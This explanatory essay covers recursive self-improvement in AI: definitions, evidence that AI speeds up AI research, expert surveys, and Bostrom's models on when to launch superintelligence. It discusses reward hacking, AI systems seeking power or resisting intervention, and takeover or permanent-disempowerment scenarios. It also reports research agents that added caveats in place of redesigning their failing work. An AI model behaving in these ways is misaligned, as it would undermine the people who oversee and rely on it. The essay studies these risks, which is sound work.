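# Self-improving AI: the stakes of success and failure, and the difficulty of specifying safe goals

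## What a self-improving AI is

A self-improving AI is an artificial intelligence system that makes itself more capable or builds a more capable system to replace it. Each changed or newly built system is a successor. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when each successor can also improve itself or build a better replacement. Some writers think enough successive improvements would lead to superintelligence, an AI more capable than humans in virtually every domain. They think it could do immense good or cause human extinction, and that an ordinary human mistake in setting its goals could determine which.

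Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) counts any case in which AI helps to improve AI, even if people still do almost all the work and the gains soon fade. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a much narrower definition in *When AI builds itself*, reserving the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement began years ago by Ord's definition but has not happened yet by Anthropic's, so people who disagree about whether it is "already here" may agree on all the facts.

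Some of the confusion about self-improving AI comes from using the term for very different activities. In the most literal case, a program rewrites its own code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. This system builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and keeps agents according to their scores on two programming benchmarks. Parts of the search procedure stay fixed throughout, which matters for the definition in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026). That paper distinguishes an agent that fixes a mistake and forgets the fix from one that stores the fix as a skill for later use. It calls development recursive only when the system also changes the procedure that generates, judges or admits its future changes.

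An AI can also train another AI. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model (the late stage of training, which refines a model that already works) and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card, the safety document that OpenAI issued with the release. Because the model Sol helped train was smaller than Sol, this was not yet an AI building a more capable one.

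Today, AI mostly plays a more limited role in improving AI. Human researchers decide what to try, and AI tools speed up the work by writing code and running experiments. People take part in every round, which limits the speed of the loop but also gives them a chance to notice when something has gone wrong.

### Good's argument and his condition

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of self-improving AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought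 that it would "unquestionably" follow if an ultraintelligent machine were built.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But it addresses the problem of control only in that proviso, which is the subject of much later writing on AI risk.

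The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", later coined the term "seed AI" for a program that can rework its own architecture as well as learn new content. Unlike Good's machine, a seed AI can start at or below human level, provided it is good enough at improving itself to begin the process.

Whether a machine is docile depends on what it pursues, and a household example can introduce the terms for describing this. A mother's *intended goal* is for her son to learn the piano. She works in the afternoons and can't listen to him, so she pays him for every hour of playing that an app records. The recorded hours are a *proxy*, a stand-in for what she wants. Playing for hours is not the same as learning to play, and any such difference between the proxy and the intended goal is a *misspecification*.

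At six, the boy can do little to exploit the difference between his mother's rule and what she intends. He plays the one tune he likes over and over, and learns something anyway. At fourteen, he records himself, leaves the recording running next to the app and goes out. The rule is the same, but the boy has more *optimising power*, meaning he can push the world more strongly towards outcomes that score highly. Leaving the recording on is *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score on the proxy in a way that defeats the intended goal. *Alignment* is the match between what the boy pursues and what his mother intends. The match would be close if he had come to care about the music rather than only the money.

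Designers of AI systems are in the same position as the mother. They cannot directly train a system on what they want, so they train it on a score, a reward or a set of human ratings. Self-improvement makes this harder because optimising power grows with each round and a successor may not pursue the same goal as the system that made it.

### Whether each round would speed up the next

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better machine might gain a lot from the first redesign, less from the next and almost nothing from the tenth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn this objection into a testable condition. They ask by what percentage the pace of further improvements changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs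 less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Economists call this percentage response an elasticity.

The effect runs along two routes. Past discoveries change how hard the next ones are, usually for the worse, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, and more capable AI does more of the research. The strength of this second route is the product of its two steps, so the condition for progress that accelerates by itself is:

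*direct effect of past discoveries + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1*

If the total is above one, growth speeds up even if nobody adds staff or computing power. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential. If it is below one, the system still improves, but its growth rate falls and progress eventually fades unless someone keeps adding outside resources. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below one, so AI's own contribution to research would have to make up the difference. The total can also drop later if research runs short of something that more capable AI does not supply, such as data, computing power for experiments or human judgement. An AI that can do all the work of AI researchers would therefore not be enough to guarantee Good's explosion.

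Ord points out that smooth growth equations hide the generation time, his term for how long one round of the loop takes. A system cannot help build its successor until it exists, and in many versions of the loop building each system takes months or years. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, so ability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the gain from each round. That would require the rounds to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord borrows an illustration that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series is over after four years. If every doubling took two years, only two would fit in the same period. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects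 a literal infinity, and he thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. But rounds of fixed length can still produce growth faster than any exponential if the gains themselves grow fast enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay in its model, between an improvement in ability and the faster research that results.

### How far AI now builds AI

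In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, and that Claude had generated more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It said that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable and that "we are not there yet". The volume of code is a loose measure of research progress, and Anthropic found that human review had become a new bottleneck.

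Estimates by the people who use the tools also have problems. METR (2026), an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities and risks, surveyed technical workers. Their median estimates were that the tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR expects the gain in speed to overstate the gain in value, and gives reasons to doubt the size of both. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic made in its February risk report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

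METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published the results on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Humans remained in control of the research, and much of the gain came from their use of AI as an assistant. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's wider range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. She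 also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot check most of it.

OpenAI has published less that an outsider could check. It aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong. In November, it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released externally to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The threshold is OpenAI's own classification of a model's abilities and doesn't measure how much research the model has led.

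Kirgis and colleagues tested directly whether an AI agent could turn a research question into a paper. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one question for each agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and open access to the web. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both of their papers failed, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

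The way the agents failed is more informative than their marks. They proposed directions close to those the human authors took, then dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and responded by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the research. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, did much the same when the test was repeated on one of the questions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the quality was unambiguously poor, and they have released the expert reviews so that others can judge.

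All of this is consistent with METR's finding. An AI can double the pace of a laboratory where people choose the questions and throw out the bad answers, and still be unable to run a research project alone. The models also differ, since the strongest ones METR examined were newer and unreleased.

A doubled pace also does not show that the loop now sustains itself. For that, the pace would have to keep rising while staff and computing power stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on their condition in September 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores the general ability of AI models. They calculate that a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that engineers report, they estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. They call this a back-of-the-envelope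 figure, note that the return has been rising, and do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon. The polls in METR's November report would raise the estimate, but they are self-reports of the kind that METR had warned about in May.

AI researchers take the prospect seriously but disagree about how it would go. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common worry was that it would amplify every other risk, closely followed by the worry that development would move too fast for people to understand or control. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.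 Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at roughly that step.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. People at the companies attributed their view to having seen first-hand how fast the field had moved. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. The interviews cannot show who is right, because Field and colleagues did not randomly choose the 182 people they invited. They also held the interviews in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR dates to that October.

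## Why both success and failure could have very large consequences

Nobody has shown that recursive self-improvement will sustain itself, but many writers have asked what would follow if it did. Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is a main source of power over the world.
2. Self-improvement could raise the intelligence of AI far above that of people.
3. What a powerful system does depends on its goals.
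4. So the outcome could be very good or very bad for humanity.

*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gave an early version of the whole argument. Yudkowsky put both "positive" and "negative" in the title because he thought people who underestimate intelligence miss the possible good as well as the possible harm.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks his own field what happens if it succeeds. He worries about a machine that works extremely well in pursuit of the wrong objective, whereas people usually worry that a machine won't work. In 2014 he wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last, unless people learn to avoid the risks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the passage. Researchers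 could succeed in building the machine, but a good outcome also requires them to give it goals that match what people want.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. He thinks humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

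### Whether intelligence brings power

Yudkowsky thinks the word "intelligence" misleads people because it makes them think of Einstein instead of the difference between humans and other animals. He argues that intelligence is powerful even compared with guns and money, because humans used it to invent both. Humans came to dominate lions and wolves by inventing things, without any great advantage in claws, teeth or armour. Charm and political skill also come from the brain, so he expects that a superhuman AI could be better than people at persuasion and long-term strategy as well as at mathematics.

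*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, draws a different lesson from human history. Ancient people had much the same brains as people today but far less control over their surroundings, because they had less knowledge and fewer tools. On this view, a clever mind has little power by itself, and people who use AI become more powerful too.

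An AI trained on most of what people have written starts with much of that knowledge, but it still needs a way to act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists autonomy, access and persistence alongside capability among the conditions for an AI to cause an existential catastrophe by itself. A mediocre system that runs a power grid can do far more damage than a brilliant one on a sealed computer. The first step of the argument is therefore much stronger for systems that people have connected to the outside world.

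### Whether AI could go far beyond people

Yudkowsky sees no reason for progress to stop near human level. He thinks the range from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the range from amoeba to human. If he is right, a system that reached the bottom of the human range would need only a little more improvement to pass the top.

Replying in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* to a later printing of the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen (2012) objects that Yudkowsky invites readers to "flash forward" to a time when AI is superhumanly intelligent without explaining how it becomes so. Allen thinks the route matters, because an AI descended from self-driving cars might carry different risks from one descended from military robots.

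The objection is weaker now than in 2012, because AI already speeds up AI research. The argument about stakes also doesn't depend on Good's intelligence explosion. AI would still end up more capable than people if it took thirty years to get there. The slower route would mainly give people more time to notice mistakes.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and most thought the slower route was more likely. They asked respondents to assume that machines could already do most human professions as well as a typical person, and then to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among the most cited AI authors, the figures were 5% and 50%, though only 29 of the 100 invited replied.

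### From what an AI could do to what it will do

A superintelligence could presumably bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but whether it would depends on what it is trying to do. Yudkowsky uses the term "giant cheesecake fallacy" for the mistake of concluding, from ability alone, that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes.

The same mistake appears in more serious arguments. One person argues that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, while another argues that people should build it because it could invent medicines that save millions of lives. Both omit the premise that the AI would decide to do these things. Without that premise, confidence that AI will cure disease is as unfounded as confidence that it will kill everyone. Allen likewise understood the point as a criticism of anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome from an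 AI's ability alone.

Yudkowsky explains why goals matter so much by comparing a superintelligence to a local driving a friend to the airport. The friend, who doesn't know the city, can't predict each turn but can predict that they will reach the airport. Similarly, someone who knew a superintelligence's goal could roughly predict the outcome without being able to follow its plans. This prediction becomes more reliable as the superintelligence becomes more capable, which makes it more important that the goal is right.

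He also warns against guessing an AI's goal by imagining what a person would want in its place. Human minds occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and he suggests that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. So he thinks it is a mistake to ask what "AIs" in general will do, and that the task is to find and build one particular system that people have solid reasons to expect will have good effects.

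Yudkowsky has since become much more certain of a bad outcome. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which sounds like the kind of prediction he used to criticise. The book avoids the fallacy only if it supplies the missing premise about goals, which it tries to do. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that the goals developers specify in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect a neural network's plans. If either claim is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, they should be less certain of their conclusion.

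An AI system might seek resources and continued operation whatever its final goal, because both help with a great many goals. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this is possible, depending on the system and the constraints around it, but they say it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

The goals of the people in charge also matter. An AI that served a dictator could be a disaster for everyone else even if it were aligned with its user. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human misuse can start with a system that works exactly as intended, and concentration of power was among the most frequent concerns of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed.

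### What success and failure would mean

Medicine is the usual example of what success could bring. A system that understood the body far better than today's researchers might find cures that would take them decades, and might slow ageing enough for people to live much longer. The economic gains could also be very large. Russell estimates in his book *Human Compatible* that giving everyone a comfortable standard of living would raise world output about tenfold.

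Yudkowsky adds that AI could protect humanity from other threats to its existence, which might include an engineered pandemic. He warns that people who overlook this could mistakenly ignore "our best hope of survival." This complicates the case for caution, because a world without advanced AI would still face those threats.

Failure could mean several different things, which writers often conflate. A *recoverable disaster* might kill many people, but the survivors could rebuild and still govern themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates of this kind of harm from 272 experts, collected over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments continued as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million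 deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single large hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so these estimates provide little evidence about whether humanity would survive.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three worse outcomes, all existential catastrophes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be alive and even rich, but they have lost any real influence over where civilisation goes, with no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a dramatic event if people handed over more and more decisions until they could no longer take them back.

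The claim that AI could cause human extinction needs a separate argument because people are hard to kill off completely. They live all over the world in very different conditions, and some would probably survive a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the process in time and why no group of survivors could adapt. Evidence that AI can break into computer systems supports an early step in such a scenario, but the later steps need evidence too.

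News reports often miss these differences. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that "most people could die". That describes disempowerment with a very high death toll, but Semafor's headline was *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

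### Conitzer's three levels

People can also disagree about self-improving AI because they are imagining machines of very different power. In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Some members proposed practical steps such as fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity. Someone else, who Conitzer thinks was serious, wanted assurance that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

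Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, concludes that the group had different outcomes in mind, and he sorts them into three levels:

- **A supercharged version of today's AI.** It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but it affects the physical world only through the connections that already exist.
- **An AI that acts directly in the physical world.** It might run factories of robots and build new ones, but people can still understand its reasoning.
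- **An AI that people cannot understand at all.** It thinks about the world in concepts they don't have.

He compares people at the third level to a dog whose owner is choosing whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The owner may sincerely want the dog's opinion, but the dog can't give a useful one and will barely understand what has happened even after the move.

Each level could turn out well or badly, but they call for very different preparations. If the first level is the limit, better cybersecurity would deal with much of the danger. At the third, people might not understand the decisions well enough to tell whether they had succeeded. Conitzer doesn't know who has thought carefully about which level to expect. Field and colleagues found a similar gap in their interviews. The researchers mostly agreed about the path to an AI that develops AI on its own, but disagreed about what would happen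 after that.

### Reasons to expect less

Conitzer also allows for a case below all three levels, in which the process fizzles out and leaves AI somewhat better but much the same in kind. The rough estimates by Cunningham and colleagues are compatible with this. The second step of the argument would fail if progress began to fade before AI had moved far beyond people, but progress could also fade only after that point.

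Others accept that AI may improve very quickly but doubt that the rest of the world would keep up. Anthropic takes this view in a passage of *When AI builds itself* that Conitzer quotes. It argues that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, bring an election forward or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. Most people would therefore experience change only as fast as these bottlenecks allow, even if the laboratories moved much faster. Conitzer reads this as a forecast that falls short of his third level and perhaps of his second. He also notes that Anthropic encourages work on how to slow or pause the technology in the same post, so it evidently doesn't think bottlenecks remove the danger.

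Bottlenecks may also hold back the benefits more than the harms. A new medicine has to go through trials before doctors can prescribe it, but someone releasing a dangerous virus doesn't need approval. According to International Business Times, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has listed persuasion, biological viruses and cyberattacks among the ways AI could do great damage, and none of these has to wait for an election. Some bottlenecks would slow a hostile system too. At Conitzer's second level, it would need factories, which take time to build.

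Narayanan and Kapoor go further and expect AI to spread much as electricity did, over decades, as organisations learn to use it. They allow for enormous change, but with people in charge throughout. Many experts' forecasts are closer to this than to a superintelligence that remakes the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast only runs to 2040, however, and the argument about stakes doesn't depend on AI reaching a given level by any particular date.

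Yudkowsky rejected this kind of comparison in his original chapter. However tall skyscrapers get, he wrote, they don't start doing their own engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI gets only as much power as people choose to give it. The disagreement is then about whether people would keep making that choice themselves. Conitzer doubts they would. He asks how often judges deciding on bail will go against a computer's "high-risk" label. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, he thinks people would find it much harder to challenge a superhuman one.

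A last objection is that extreme outcomes are less likely than ordinary ones. Many systems might compete and check one another, or people might correct most mistakes and end up with a mixture of gains and losses. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents to assume that machines could carry out most human professions, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table shows the average answers.

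| Outcome | All respondents | Most cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 8% |

The respondents thought a middling outcome more likely than an extreme one. The three middle outcomes add up to 58% for the whole group and 72% for the most cited authors, which leaves 42% and 28% for the two extremes combined. The conclusion of the four-step argument is only that either extreme could happen, and the respondents agreed with that. However, their answers are more than a decade old and came from just 170 people, many of whom had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised.

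### What AI researchers expect now

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

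The most quoted question is about the chance that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from 2023. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the new round, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%. Because the question covers both extinction and disempowerment, the answers don't show how likely researchers think extinction alone is.

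Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey for how it framed the question. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that it assigned different versions of the question at random, and that each produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. It says a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes" served as another check. This is good evidence that the exact wording didn't produce the result, but people may still give higher numbers once someone has raised the subject of extinction. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. That needn't conflict with the survey, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

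Wording clearly affected other answers in the survey. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year difference, which is a good reason not to read much into a change of a few percentage points in the estimates of catastrophe. It also thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

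Many researchers take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from machines of this ability were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

For a smaller and more recent poll, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026 whether a system capable of improving itself could be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not plausible at all. They were more hopeful about AI in general, with 48.5% expecting its long-term effect to be fairly or very good and 9.7% expecting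 it to be extremely negative. These percentages are rough because the poll had so few respondents.

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so none of these figures is a measured frequency. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Researchers who take the danger seriously also disagree about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and 34% said the same of slower development.

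## Whether stakes this large favour speed or delay

Someone who accepts that superintelligence could be extremely good or extremely bad still has to decide whether to hurry. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people meanwhile die of diseases the system might have cured. The right choice depends on whose interests count and on how much safer each year of waiting would make the system.

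### If future generations count fully

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. He supposes that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each, so humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling there. He gets far larger numbers by assuming that people could live as computer simulations, but says that only the rough size matters. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, would seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

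Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what the future could hold, while extinction wastes all of it. If humanity could use these resources for a billion years, raising the chance of getting them by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of use. He therefore says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

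However, delay helps only if it lowers the total risk to humanity, including the risk from other threats that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented. The argument also assumes that well-being adds up across people who may never exist, and that a life in the distant future counts about as much as a life now. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an online essay, rejects the view that AI needs a different kind of analysis from ordinary policy questions, and identifies *Astronomical Waste* as the foundation of that view.

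Bostrom noted in 2003 that the conclusion changes on a *person-affecting* view, on which people who exist or will exist anyway matter, but it is no loss if other people are never born. Extinction is then bad mainly because it cuts short the lives of people now alive. Those who might live to see ageing cured also have a reason to want the cure soon. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of everyone dying in a catastrophe.

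### If only people now alive count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom weighs speed against delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless something changes.

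His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, their death rate stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the break-even risk is about 97%. If success only raised the 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be about 33%.

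The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

*break-even risk = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)*

Here *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

The break-even risk is as high as 97% almost entirely because the possible gain is so large. A 3% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people would give up for it, but few would take that bet. Bostrom's later models allow for this, partly by valuing distant years less than near ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a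 year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

### What each year of waiting buys

Launching now or never are not the only options, so Bostrom adds a model in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting a year makes a launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit from it. The wait is worthwhile as long as the year's fall in risk is larger than the chance of missing a launch that would have worked. The best delay, in years, is:

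*t\* = (1/r) × ln [ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]*

In this formula *p₀* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. A fall of 5% a year, for example, makes *r* about 0.051. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

The formula also implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*), however high it started. The table gives that level and the resulting wait for two starting risks, assuming no discounting.

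| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Launch at or below this risk | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1% | 2 years | 2 years |

The waits in the table are short when safety research progresses either very fast or very slowly. Very fast progress soon makes the risk so small that there is little to gain from waiting longer. If progress is very slow, another year hardly improves the odds, and people keep dying in the meantime. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate. The one exception is when the risk is close to 100% and barely falls, in which case it is best never to launch.

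If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching at once gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting nine years raises the average to about 774, even though the risk is still 32%. Waiting forty years cuts the risk to about 6%, but the average drops to about 507 years because nearly two thirds of those alive at the start would have died before the launch.

For lower risks, the model gives almost no reason to wait. If the starting risk is 10%, the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, the best delay is zero unless safety research cuts the risk by about 20% a year or more. Even with faster research, the best delay is always under two years.

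A similar calculation for the survival of humanity favours a much longer delay. The danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first, which is much less likely in any given year than one person's death. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, and that launching now carries a 50% risk, which safety research reduces by a tenth of its remaining level each year. The best time to launch is then in about 38 years, when the risk is just under 1%. If only people now alive count, the best time is in nine years, when the risk is 19%. About six in ten people now alive would die before the 38 years had passed.

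People now alive don't all have the same interests either. With the same 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, someone with 60 years left would do best to wait nearly 13 years, and someone with ten years left would do best to launch within about four months. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. He thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical views recommend, would favour an earlier date.

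### Why the timing of a pause matters

The pace of safety research will probably change once an AI capable of becoming a superintelligence exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the AI itself and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very fast progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

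In this version of the model, the best plan is often to build the system, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. In some cases it is also worth speeding up development to reach this productive stage sooner. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on developers being able to stop at the right moment and on the finished system being safe enough to study.

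He also considers the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this model, researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a further 20%, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. Such tests are good at identifying a very dangerous system but poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the people in charge would launch even after a failure.

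A pause could also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including these:

- Research moves to less careful developers or into secret military programmes.
- Hardware keeps improving during the pause, so AI makes a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ends.
- A pause comes too early, seems pointless, and leaves people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- A temporary halt becomes permanent.

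He gives no probabilities for these, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He says that his analysis does not support any particular policy.

### Objections to the 2026 models

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom has long influenced his thinking about AI, but he finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent. He objects first that the models leave out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom left that half of the analysis for later, but Häggström adds that nobody will get to do it if a launch goes wrong.

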